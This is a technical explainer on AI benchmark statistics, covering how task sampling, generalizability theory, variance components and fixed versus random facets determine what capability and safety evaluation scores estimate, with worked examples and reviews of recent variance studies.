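# How task sampling determines what AI capability benchmarks estimate

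## What does a benchmark score estimate?

An AI capability benchmark is a set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure what an AI model can do. Benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several thousand. Each problem is called a task (or an "item" in psychometrics, the study of measuring human abilities), and each attempt by a model at a task is called a run. A task can be anything from a multiple-choice chemistry question to a programming job that would take a person a day. Software often does the grading. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, covers such automated evaluations, in which the grader is often itself a language model. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model passes.

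A dangerous-capability evaluation applies the same method to abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A model can fail a task only because the prompt was poor or it lacked a tool, so evaluators try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They often use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The results may be used in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The inability argument is the part of a safety case meant to show that the model cannot do the harmful thing.

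People mostly use benchmark scores to draw conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark. A company that reports 70% on 100 programming problems wants its customers to conclude something about their own programming problems. A developer who reports 0% on 50 hacking tasks in a safety case needs to conclude something about the hacking that real attackers would attempt. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that evaluators present such scores as simple measurements when they are inferences, and that every such inference assumes some theory of what a capability is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) quotes Michael Kane, a theorist of human testing, who held that almost every interpretation of a test score generalizes beyond the tester's observations. It also gives two examples from machine learning. Researchers treat good scores on ImageNet, a collection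 of labelled photographs, as progress in image classification generally. And when many models all predict people's life outcomes badly, researchers may conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict in principle. Inability arguments also generalize from failures on the tasks tested.

### Three readings of one number

A score of 70% can estimate a model's benchmark accuracy, which is its expected score on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. It can also estimate the model's generalized accuracy, which is its expected score over the whole domain, or universe, of tasks the benchmark is supposed to represent. Readers can also take it as a forecast of how the model will perform in real use, where nobody has written the tasks in advance.

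The terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance conditional on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model passes task *i* on a single run, benchmark accuracy is the average of *p*ᵢ over the tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average of *p*ᵢ over the domain.

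Even benchmark accuracy is something that evaluators have to estimate. Language models normally produce their output with an element of chance, so the same model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and a score from one run per task will wobble around the true average. An estimate of generalized accuracy carries that wobble plus another source of chance: a different set of tasks from the same domain might have been easier or harder for this model. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the document, gives this as the reason why confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. (A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would catch the true value in 95% of repetitions.)

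Most evaluators who report an interval use a textbook formula, the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. According to NIST, this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide, or "under-confident", for benchmark accuracy. Readers therefore can't tell whether an interval is right unless the evaluator says which accuracy it describes. The NIST team prefers a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the tasks.

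### A test as a sample of tasks

The idea that a test is a sample is much older than AI benchmarks. Under classical test theory, which Charles Spearman began in 1904, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error:

X = T + E

The true score T is the average score a person would get over an endless series of parallel tests. Few pairs of real tests come close to meeting the strict conditions for being parallel, which Chen and Krauss (2004) set out in *Reliability*. For example, scores on all parallel tests must have the same distribution and correlate equally with one another.

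Domain sampling treats a test as a sample from a large set of possible tasks, called the domain, and defines the true score as the average over all the tasks in it. Two tests no longer have to be equivalent, as long as both are samples from the same domain. The score on either one estimates the domain average, just as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates the vote. Chen and Krauss trace the approach to Jackson (1939) and the psychologist Robert Tryon (1957), and treat generalizability theory, the work of Lee Cronbach and his colleagues, as its later development.

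Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call a 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser the first on generalizability theory. Most researchers date the theory from a 1972 book by the same three and Harinder Nanda, but Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, point out that the four did the research behind it mainly in the 1960s. In a passage that Shavelson and Webb reproduce, the book says that someone who makes a decision from a score almost never cares about the particular questions, tester or moment of testing. Other questions and another tester would have served as well. Ideally, the decision-maker would have the test-taker's average over all acceptable observations, which the book calls the universe score. Reliability then means how accurately one can generalize from the sample of observations to that universe.

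The mention of testers and moments goes beyond Tryon, because tasks are only one facet of a measurement. A facet is any condition of testing that could have been different. For an AI model, the facets include the task, the prompt, the scaffold, the grader and the run. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores into variance components for these facets.

A true score or universe score is only an average. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, warn against confusing it with the truth, because any systematic bias in the observations stays in their mean. If a grader accepts wrong answers throughout the domain, or the model saw most of the domain's tasks in training, generalized accuracy is inflated, and sampling more tasks will only make the estimate of that inflated figure more precise.

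The other caution is that a benchmark needs a domain to sample from. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, insists on a rule that settles which tasks belong. His example is a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies. A test that asks about all nine covers the whole domain, so there is nothing left to sample. He suggests that Haydn's 104 symphonies might be treated as a virtually infinite domain. With AI benchmarks, the difficulty is deciding which tasks belong. "Arithmetic problems with two three-digit numbers" is a clear rule, but "hacking tasks" is barely a rule at all. NIST's definition of generalized accuracy relies on the word "similar", and the evaluator has to specify in what respect the tasks are similar. McDonald adds that writing test items is unlike drawing people at random from a population. Many AI benchmarks are convenience samples, made up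 of tasks that were available, cheap or easy to grade, so the random draw in the arithmetic below is an assumption.

### Seventy percent on 100 tasks

Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 70 of them.

Take first a claim about the domain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide for people who test language models, treats the questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". On that view the model's result on each new task is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with a probability of about 0.7, and the standard error of the score is

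√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so generalized accuracy lies somewhere between about 61% and 79%.

If the claim concerns only the 100 tasks, the uncertainty depends on how consistent the model is from run to run, and one run per task cannot reveal that. Three quite different models could each have produced the 70%:

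| Behavior on the 100 tasks | 95% interval for these 100 tasks | 95% interval for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes 70, always fails 30 | exactly 70% | 61% to 79% |
| Always passes 60, always fails 20, passes the other 20 half of the time | 66% to 74% | 61% to 79% |
| Passes every task with probability 0.7 | 61% to 79% | 61% to 79% |

The table's figures come from splitting one variance into two parts. For a task drawn at random, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Part of this is the variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks, and the rest is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures the model's inconsistency on the same task. Only this inconsistency adds uncertainty to benchmark accuracy. It is zero for the model in the top row, which would score 70 again on the same tasks. For the model in the middle row it is 0.05 (a fifth of the tasks, each contributing 0.25),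 which gives a standard error of √(0.05 / 100), or 2.2 points. For the model in the bottom row, all the tasks are equally hard, so swapping them for others would add no uncertainty and the two intervals are the same.

Repeating each task narrows the interval for the benchmark's 100 tasks far more than the interval for the domain. If the model in the middle row made ten runs at every task, the interval for the 100 tasks would shrink to roughly 69% to 71%. The interval for the domain would still reach from 62% to 78%, because the extra runs give the evaluator no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

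The domain interval can also be too narrow. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 task families of five, and the tasks in each family are so alike that the model passes or fails all five together. The evaluator then has only 20 independent observations, and the interval runs from about 50% to 90%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such grouping, whenever questions come in related sets.

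The same reasoning shows how two models can differ in benchmark accuracy but not detectably in generalized accuracy. NIST reports this pattern for some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Suppose model A passes 70 of the 100 tasks and model B passes 64, and both models get the same results on every run. More runs would not change A's six-point lead on these tasks. Now suppose A passes 18 tasks that B fails, and B passes 12 that A fails. The 95% interval for the difference over the domain then runs from about −5 to +17 points, so another sample of tasks could easily put B ahead. If A had instead passed every task B passed plus six more, the interval would have run from about 1 to 11 points, and the lead would probably have held up on new tasks. The headline scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the task-by-task results to tell them apart.

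### From the domain to real use

These calculations apply only within the domain. Psychometricians have long treated it as a separate question whether the domain resembles the situation people care about. In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes how well a test samples its domain from how relevant the domain is to the user's purpose. She cites a strict standard, proposed by Edward Cureton in 1951, that what people do in the test with the test materials should agree with what they do in the natural situation with the actual materials. Robert Guion, another specialist she reviews, would ask that an employment test also score the work as the employer would.

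Few AI benchmarks meet that standard. Their tasks are usually self-contained, with answers a program can check, while a real request may be vague, depend on documents nobody has supplied, or change halfway through. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies for real-world performance and says they can be read as evidence of broader ability only if the model has not trained on their data and has learned the concepts they are about. It also notes that performance can fall sharply after mild changes to the input.

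Good scores in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis that a model is capable in general. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that they fit narrower hypotheses equally well, such as that the model does well on short tasks that have a familiar format and need no tools. To distinguish these hypotheses, an evaluator has to vary the suspected condition or sample the target cases themselves. Adding a fifth subject in the same short, familiar format would not help. For dangerous capabilities, a benchmark could overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. A real company's network may be messier and better defended than the test network, but an attacker may also have more time, better tools and more patience than the evaluators.

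### The four parts of a capability claim

"The model scores 70%" describes only the runs that produced the score. A checkable claim about anything beyond those runs must specify the model, the domain, the testing conditions, and the quantity being estimated.

Naming the model means specifying its version and whether the claim also covers that model after further training. Naming the domain means giving a rule for what belongs to it, as McDonald asks. Without such a rule, a benchmark has no single reliability. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* argues that a test's reliability depends on the universe to which the user generalizes, and classical test theory leaves that universe implicit.

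Testing conditions are all the facets other than the task: prompt, scaffold, tools, time limit, grader, and number of attempts. They can matter as much as the tasks do. Jo and Wilson reworded the questions in eight sets of tasks from two benchmarks and gave them to seven small open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task set, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings. The original score was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by up to 15 points. These models were weak by current standards and stronger ones may be steadier, but Jo and Wilson also found this kind of bias in GPT-4.1, then a leading model. An argument that a model can't do something sets a higher bar for the choice of conditions than a leaderboard does, because it has to hold under the best elicitation a determined user could manage.

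The quantity is what the claim says about the scores: an average, a ranking, a threshold or a worst case. The formulas above estimate an average. A ranking can be right even when an unlucky sample makes the average wrong because, as Shavelson and Webb explain, an unusually hard test form lowers everyone's score without changing the order. But the order can change when different tasks are hard for different models, as they were for A and B. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially reorder the methods being compared. Support for a threshold claim depends on where the threshold is. The interval from 61% to 79% supports the claim that the model would pass more than half of the domain, but leaves open whether it would pass two thirds. A worst-case claim concerns the most harmful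 thing in the domain that the model can do. An average may be of little use for this, because a model that passes 5% of a set of hacking tasks might pass each of them occasionally by luck, or might succeed at one kind of attack every time.

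## How is variation in scores divided among models, tasks and test conditions?

When several models attempt the same tasks several times each, their scores vary with the model, the task, how well the model suits the task, and chance differences between runs. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate how much each source contributes, and counts as error only the variation that could make a particular claim wrong. The calculations use analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, points out that generalizability theory doesn't use the significance tests that usually accompany this technique, and focuses on how large each source of variation is.

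### The model behind a score

Let Xₘₜᵣ be the score of model *m* on task *t* in run *r*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The theory writes this score as a sum:

Xₘₜᵣ = μ + aₘ + bₜ + cₘₜ + eₘₜᵣ

- μ, the grand mean, is the average score over all the models and all the tasks in the domain.
- aₘ, the model effect, is how far the model's own average over the domain lies above or below μ. Adding it to μ gives the model's generalized accuracy.
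- bₜ, the task effect, is how much easier or harder the task is than the average task, for models in general.
- cₘₜ, the model-by-task effect, is how much better or worse this model does on this task than its overall ability and the task's overall difficulty would predict. Statisticians call such a term an interaction.
- eₘₜᵣ, the run effect, is the luck of the single run.

Suppose the grand mean is 0.72. A model that averages 0.80 over the domain has a model effect of +0.08, and a task that models pass 45% of the time has a task effect of −0.27. Adding these effects to the grand mean gives the model an expected pass probability of 0.53 on that task. If its actual probability is 0.70, perhaps because its training data included a similar problem, the model-by-task effect is +0.17. The run effect is then +0.30 for a successful run, which scores 1, and −0.70 for a failed run, which scores 0.

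The theory treats the models and tasks as independent random draws, and it defines every effect as a deviation from an average. The effects are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(t) + σ²(mt) + σ²(r)

The four terms on the right are the variance components. An invented example gives them these values:

| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
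| Model | 0.010 | 10 points |
| Task | 0.080 | 28 points |
| Model-by-task | 0.060 | 24 points |
| Run | 0.050 | 22 points |

The total variance is 0.200, as expected for pass-or-fail scores when about 72% are passes. Differences between models account for only a twentieth of it. The variance components describe a single run at one task, which is too little to judge a model on. Averaging scores over many tasks shrinks every component except the one for differences between models, so their share of the total grows.

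### Why rankings depend on the model-by-task component

If two models attempt the same task, subtracting one score from the other cancels the grand mean and the task effect. The remaining difference consists of the difference between the two model effects, which the evaluator wants to know, plus differences in the model-by-task and run effects, which can make the model that is weaker on average score higher.

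Repeated runs average out the run effects but not the model-by-task effect, because a task that happens to suit model A will suit it on every run. A textbook chapter on reliability from Stanford's AIMS Lab gives the examples of a model that has memorized one question and a question that is unusually easy for one family of models. Averaging out such advantages requires more tasks, with different quirks.

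In the invented example, the model-by-task component is six times the model component, so a model's score on any single task usually depends more on how well the model suits that task than on how good it is overall.

### Crossed and nested designs

The task effect cancels only if both models attempted the same tasks. In the theory, the models are the "object of measurement", and the sets of conditions they are tested under, such as tasks and runs, are "facets". Models and tasks are crossed when every model attempts every task. Similarly, two facets are crossed when each condition of one occurs with each condition of the other. A facet is nested when each of its conditions belongs to only one condition of something else. Runs are nested within model-task pairs, because model A's third run at a task has no connection with model B's third run at it. In a leaderboard that combines several benchmarks,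 tasks are nested within benchmarks.

Nesting combines variance components that a crossed design would keep separate. If two companies each test their own model on their own private tasks, the tasks are nested within models, and a higher score could come from a better model or easier tasks. In the example, the task and model-by-task components combine into a single component of 0.080 + 0.060 = 0.140, all of which counts as error in a comparison of the two scores.

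A nested design is easy to mistake for a crossed one. Verhelst (2004), in a guide to generalizability theory for the Council of Europe, gives the example of young musicians who each play a piece once in front of a whole jury. One slip lowers every juror's mark. The marks would contain independent slips only if the musician played the piece again for each juror. Verhelst applies the point to a study of the reading test in PISA, the international survey of school students. Four raters scored each answer, but each student answered each question only once. The student-by-question interaction accounted for 50% to 61% of the variance in the five countries studied, compared with 13% to 22% for students. Part of that interaction must be students' slips and lucky guesses, which the design could not separate from real strengths and weaknesses. An AI evaluator who has four graders score a single transcript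 per task will have the same problem, because all four grades come from one run.

### Estimating the components

Evaluators can't observe the effects directly, so they estimate the variance components from a table of scores. This step is called a G study, and a D study then uses the components to predict how precise other designs would be. The most common method of estimation uses mean squares. The mean square for models is the variance of the models' average scores multiplied by the number of scores in each average, and the mean square for tasks is calculated the same way. The model-by-task mean square is based on what remains in each model's average on each task after removing the model and task averages. The run mean square is based on the spread of scores across repeated runs of the same model on the same task.

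Each mean square has an expected value made up of components. With n_m models, n_t tasks and n_r runs per task, these are:

| Mean square | Expected value | With 10 models, 40 tasks and 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | σ²(r) + n_r σ²(mt) + n_t n_r σ²(m) | 2.35 |
| Tasks | σ²(r) + n_r σ²(mt) + n_m n_r σ²(t) | 4.35 |
| Model-by-task | σ²(r) + n_r σ²(mt) | 0.35 |
| Runs | σ²(r) | 0.05 |

The evaluator sets the observed mean squares equal to these expressions and solves for the components, starting with the run component, which is 0.05. The model-by-task component is (0.35 − 0.05)/5 = 0.060, the task component is (4.35 − 0.35)/50 = 0.080, and the model component is (2.35 − 0.35)/200 = 0.010. The last step subtracts 0.35 because chance spreads the models' observed averages further apart than their generalized accuracies.

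With only one run per task, the bottom row disappears. The model-by-task mean square then estimates the sum of two components, 0.110, and no analysis can separate them. The AIMS Lab chapter explains that a model's single pass could mean it is especially good at that task or that it made a lucky guess.

The subtractions can also produce a negative estimate, although a variance can't be negative. Suppose ten models are almost equally good, and by chance their averages lie unusually close together, giving a mean square for models of 0.30. The estimated model component is then (0.30 − 0.35)/200 = −0.00025. Shavelson and Webb attribute negative estimates either to this kind of sampling error or to a wrong statistical model of the scores. The usual remedy, which Cronbach and his colleagues suggested in 1972, is to replace the negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across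 Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does this before computing its coefficients. The remedy is convenient but makes the estimates slightly biased.

The meaning of a negative estimate is less settled. Verhelst says that it usually indicates a true variance near zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which uses the theory to study how models rank outcomes, reports which components came out negative and interprets them more cautiously, as a failure of the design to separate a facet from noise. This interpretation is safer when a facet has only two or three conditions, as prompts and scaffolds often do, because an estimate from so few conditions is very imprecise.

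Positive estimates can also be imprecise. Shavelson and Webb call estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory, and describe simulations in which stable estimates for a facet required at least eight conditions of it. The invented example has 2,000 scores but only ten models. By the standard formula they give, its model component of 0.010 has a standard error of about 0.0055. Adding one standard error to the component raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.85 to 0.90, and subtracting one lowers it to 0.72. In a real evaluation, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds and reported a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.88 for its coefficient.

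Mean squares are simple to use when every model has attempted every task the same number of times. Real leaderboards have missing scores, so the sums of squares behind them no longer divide the total variation cleanly among its sources. Evaluators then use mixed models, which are regressions that can include both fixed and random effects and that estimate all the variance components together. These are usually fitted by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the components that best account for the available scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used mean squares for its main analysis and REML for a check that included a model with no scores on one benchmark.

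Pass-or-fail scores are another reason to use a mixed model. Simply adding effects to the grand mean can predict impossible probabilities. For example, a grand mean of 0.72, a model effect of +0.20 and a task effect of +0.25 add up to 1.17. The model-by-task effect has to offset the excess, so a ceiling on scores can itself create an interaction. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds scale, which has no floor or ceiling. Because its leaderboard data have many gaps, it also uses Bayesian estimation, which starts from a plausible range for each variance component and rules out negative values. The sizes of its components can't be compared with those in the example, because on the log-odds scale the chance element in a single pass or fail has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.3.

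### Relative and absolute error

How much error a score contains depends on the claim. For a ranking, only the effects that can change the order of the models count. The theory calls their combined variance the relative error:

relative error = [σ²(mt) + σ²(r)/n_r] / n_t

A claim about a model's level, such as "this model passes 70% of tasks in the domain", can also go wrong because the benchmark's tasks were easier or harder than average. The absolute error therefore includes the task component:

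absolute error = [σ²(t) + σ²(mt) + σ²(r)/n_r] / n_t

Each error has its own coefficient between 0 and 1. The generalizability coefficient uses the relative error, and the dependability coefficient uses the absolute error:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + relative error]

dependability coefficient = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + absolute error]

With 40 tasks and 5 runs, the example works out as follows:

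relative error = (0.060 + 0.050/5) / 40 = 0.070/40 = 0.00175

generalizability coefficient = 0.010 / 0.01175 = 0.85

absolute error = (0.080 + 0.060 + 0.050/5) / 40 = 0.150/40 = 0.00375

dependability coefficient = 0.010 / 0.01375 = 0.73

Verhelst interprets these numbers as correlations between two rounds of testing. If all the models took a second benchmark of 40 new tasks from the same domain, their new scores would correlate at about 0.85 with their old ones. If every model instead got its own random set of 40 tasks in each round, the correlation would be 0.73, because some models would draw easy sets and others hard ones. So 0.73 is the relevant figure when companies compare scores from different private benchmarks.

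The standard errors, which are the square roots of the error variances, are often more useful than the coefficients. Here they are 4.2 percentage points for a model's standing relative to the others and 6.1 points for its level. A coefficient also depends on which models took part. If the ten models' generalized accuracies had varied by a standard deviation of 3 points rather than 10, the generalizability coefficient would have been 0.34 on the same tasks and with the same standard error. Brennan warns that coefficients almost always need the error variances beside them. For a safety case about a single model, the standard error of the level is the relevant figure, because the spread of the other models doesn't matter.

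Claims about whether a model scores above a threshold have their own dependability coefficient. It adds the squared distance between the grand mean and the threshold to the model variance, in both the numerator and the denominator. With a grand mean of 72%, the coefficient is 0.94 for a threshold of 50% and 0.73 for a threshold of 70%. Shavelson and Webb think that when a test sorts people into those above and below a threshold, the chances of the two possible errors matter more than the coefficient, since one error may be much more serious than the other. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model and wrongly flagging a harmless one are errors of this kind.

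### What happens when the tasks are fixed

All of these figures depend on treating the tasks as a random facet, meaning a sample from a larger domain about which the evaluator wants to draw conclusions. A facet is fixed when the conclusions concern only the conditions the evaluator used. The evaluator can't tell from the scores whether a facet is random or fixed. In a teaching module on the theory, Brennan stresses that the investigator decides which prompts and raters belong to the universe, and that another investigator might decide differently.

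Fixing the tasks turns the claim into one about benchmark accuracy. A model's special advantage on these 40 tasks is now part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so the model-by-task component moves from the error to the signal:

signal = σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/n_t = 0.010 + 0.0015 = 0.0115

error = σ²(r) / (n_t n_r) = 0.050/200 = 0.00025

coefficient = 0.0115 / 0.01175 = 0.98

| Claim | Signal | Error | Coefficient | Standard error |
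|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of models over the domain | 0.0100 | 0.00175 | 0.85 | 4.2 points |
| Level of a model over the domain | 0.0100 | 0.00375 | 0.73 | 6.1 points |
| Order or level on these 40 tasks | 0.0115 | 0.00025 | 0.98 | 1.6 points |

Treating the tasks as fixed raises the reliability from 0.85 to 0.98 with no new scores. The total of signal and error for ranking the models is still 0.01175, but 0.0015 of it now counts as signal instead of error. Brennan shows the same effect with real data from a California science test, in which students did five practical tasks, each scored by three raters. The coefficient was 0.73 with the tasks treated as random and 0.98 with them treated as fixed.

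The higher figure, 0.98, supports only the narrower claim that the same models would finish in nearly the same order if they took the same 40 tasks again. It does not account for the chance that 40 other tasks might have produced a different order. An evaluator who runs the benchmark twice and correlates the results will get 0.98, and may well report it as evidence that the benchmark ranks models reliably in general.

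Brennan connects the two figures with an argument by the test theorist Michael Kane, which divides the inference from an observed score to the domain into two steps. The first goes from the score to the model's true average on the 40 tasks, with a coefficient of 0.98. The second goes from that average to the model's average over the domain, with a coefficient of 0.010/0.0115, or 0.87. The product of the two coefficients is 0.85. Treating the tasks as fixed while drawing conclusions about the domain omits the second step.

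The argument also explains why making a test more uniform can raise its reliability but lower its validity, an old puzzle in psychometrics. If the model-by-task component in the example doubled to 0.120, the coefficient for fixed tasks would rise very slightly, still rounding to 0.98, while the coefficient for the domain would fall from 0.85 to 0.75. A developer could have this effect by training a model on problems that closely resembled the benchmark's, which would leave the scores just as repeatable but less informative about other tasks.

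### Prompts, scaffolds, graders and elicitation

Every other test condition can be added to the statistical model in the same way as the task, with its own effect and interactions with the other factors. A grader's leniency raises all the scores without changing the ranking if it applies equally to every AI model, but leniency toward one model in particular (a model-by-grader effect) can change the ranking. Likewise, some prompts and scaffolds help every model, while others suit one model better than another.

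If an evaluator crosses *n_s* scaffolds with the tasks, the relative error for ranking the models becomes

relative error = σ²(mt)/n_t + σ²(ms)/n_s + σ²(mts, r)/(n_t n_s)

where σ²(ms) is the model-by-scaffold component and σ²(mts, r) combines the three-way interaction with the luck of a single run. Each term shrinks only when the evaluator adds conditions of the facets in its denominator. More tasks do nothing for the model-by-scaffold term.

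Hardy and colleagues distinguish the underlying model from the complete system of model and scaffold. Whether variation due to the fit between model and scaffold counts as error depends on which of these the evaluator wants to rank. It is part of the signal for a customer who wants the best finished product, but it is error for a researcher who wants to know which model is more capable. Hardy and colleagues found that current leaderboards rank complete systems far more reliably than they rank underlying models.

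Evaluators also have to decide which of the new facets are random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompt wordings as random because other wordings would have worked as well. It treats the language model that grades the answers as fixed because evaluators usually choose a grader deliberately and don't want to generalize to other graders. Messing also treats sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, as fixed, and compares it to the dose of a drug.

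A hundred hours of prompt improvement should generally produce higher scores than ten, so different levels of elicitation effort also can't be treated as interchangeable samples from one pool. An inability argument has to hold under strong elicitation, so a universe score that averages over low and high effort would be the wrong quantity for it. It makes more sense to fix effort at the highest level the evaluator can manage, or to test several levels and report how the score changes. Either way, the result applies only to the effort the evaluators actually made.

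### Facets held at one setting

Most evaluations use one scaffold, one grader and one prompt template. A facet with only one setting doesn't vary in the data, so the table of components has no row for it. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". The facet still affects the scores, but its effects are merged with others, so the analysis understates the error and overstates the coefficients.

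Suppose that the evaluator in the invented example used one scaffold throughout. The model component of 0.010 then contains both the models' real differences and the way each model happens to suit that scaffold. If a further study showed that 0.004 of it came from suiting the scaffold, the component for the models themselves would be only 0.006, and the generalizability coefficient for ranking them across scaffolds would be

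0.006 / (0.006 + 0.004 + 0.00175) = 0.51

The evaluator had reported 0.85 from the same scores. Claims about a model's level are less reliable, because the scaffold may also have raised or lowered every model's score together. If these shared effects had a standard deviation of 5 points across scaffolds, the standard error of a model's level would be about 10 points instead of 6. The original data would have shown no sign of this extra error.

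Sampling more tasks doesn't fix the problem. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of tasks grew, because the intervals narrowed around a figure that the choice of prompt and grader had already shifted. Repeating the whole study doesn't help either if each repetition has the same weakness. Brennan describes testing organizations that call their essay scoring reliable because two raters agreed closely in study after study, each of which used a single essay question. Those correlations can't separate a student's ability from their luck with the question. Similarly, ten benchmarks that each report stable rankings with a single scaffold wouldn't show whether each ranking holds with a different scaffold.

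Brennan considers a scoring program that marks every answer in an essay test. If the program has a quirk that favors some students, the quirk affects all their answers, whereas such quirks might average out if a different rater marked each question. In his hypothetical data, the coefficient is 0.69 when one program marks every question and 0.73 when a separate rater marks each one. He also objects to the usual practice of validating such programs by comparing them with human raters. The comparison counts disagreement among the humans as error but treats the program as fixed, and therefore free of error. The same problem arises when an evaluator checks a language model's grading of other models against people but never against a second automated grader.

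Brennan recommends running a study with at least two conditions of every facet. This can be a side study with fewer models or tasks than the main evaluation, as long as it crosses the models with the facet that the main evaluation kept constant. Without such a study, he suggests reporting a range. His example is an essay test with two fixed types of essay and one question of each type, so the effects of question and type can't be separated. Treating both as random gives a coefficient of 0.68, and treating both as fixed gives 0.92. The correct value is 0.78, but it can't be calculated from the test's own data. A hacking benchmark with one task for each type of attack has the same structure, and its evaluators could report both ends of the range.

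## What have variance studies of AI evaluations found?

Since late 2025, researchers have split the variance of real AI scores into its sources in more than a dozen evaluations. Consistent differences between models usually account for a small part of the variance. Much more comes from how well particular models suit particular benchmarks, scaffolds or graders, or from random variation between runs. The studies differ on which of these matters most, partly because they measured different things.

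### Safety scores across benchmarks and scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether a model has an overall level of safety that persists when the benchmark and the scaffold change. It used 60,112 scored responses from six models, which answered four benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One model had no valid sycophancy scores, so the main analysis used the other five. This gave 80 average scores, one for each combination of model, benchmark and setup (direct or one of the three scaffolds).

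The generalizability coefficient for ranking the models was 0.251. The variance component for models was about 0.0007, so the models' overall safety levels had a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points. The coefficient implies a standard error of about 4.5 points for each model's overall average, which is larger than the spread among the models. Nearly all of this error came from the model-by-benchmark interaction, which made up about 59% of the random variance. In the paper's projection, doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

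The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.879. To calculate it, the study resampled its five models with replacement 10,000 times. Each sample contains only three or four different models on average, so the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. The coefficient was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models, and 0.00 with the data before exclusions, and all three intervals also included zero.

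The interval is so wide that the overall safety score could be useless for ranking models or very good at it. These data therefore can't justify basing a release decision on such a score, which is all *Safety Under Scaffolding* claims. They don't show that such scores are unreliable. More benchmarks would make the overall score more reliable, but estimating the coefficient precisely would also require more models.

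In the same study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual responses, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But one scaffold, which splits a question among several calls to the model and leaves the answer options out of most of them, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opposite changes like these largely cancel out in the scaffold's main effect, which is an average across models.

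### Tasks and runs

Other studies measure variance within a single benchmark. NIST separated variation between tasks from variation between runs for 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). In BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are logically valid). On "Penguins in a Table", the models were fairly consistent across runs of the same question, but their scores varied a lot between questions. On "Formal Fallacies", scores varied less between questions and more between runs.

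A single run per question would not have revealed this difference. Repeated runs would make the Formal Fallacies estimate more precise than new questions would, and the reverse is true for Penguins. Difficulty labels are a poor substitute for this analysis. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the difficulty assigned by question writers was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

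AI agents, which take many steps and use tools, have more opportunities for luck to matter. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. For each model, they calculated the share of the variance that lay between tasks, with the rest coming from differences between runs:

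| Tasks | GPT-4o with search: accuracy | Task share | GPT-5 with search: accuracy | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53 tasks) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 (86 tasks) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
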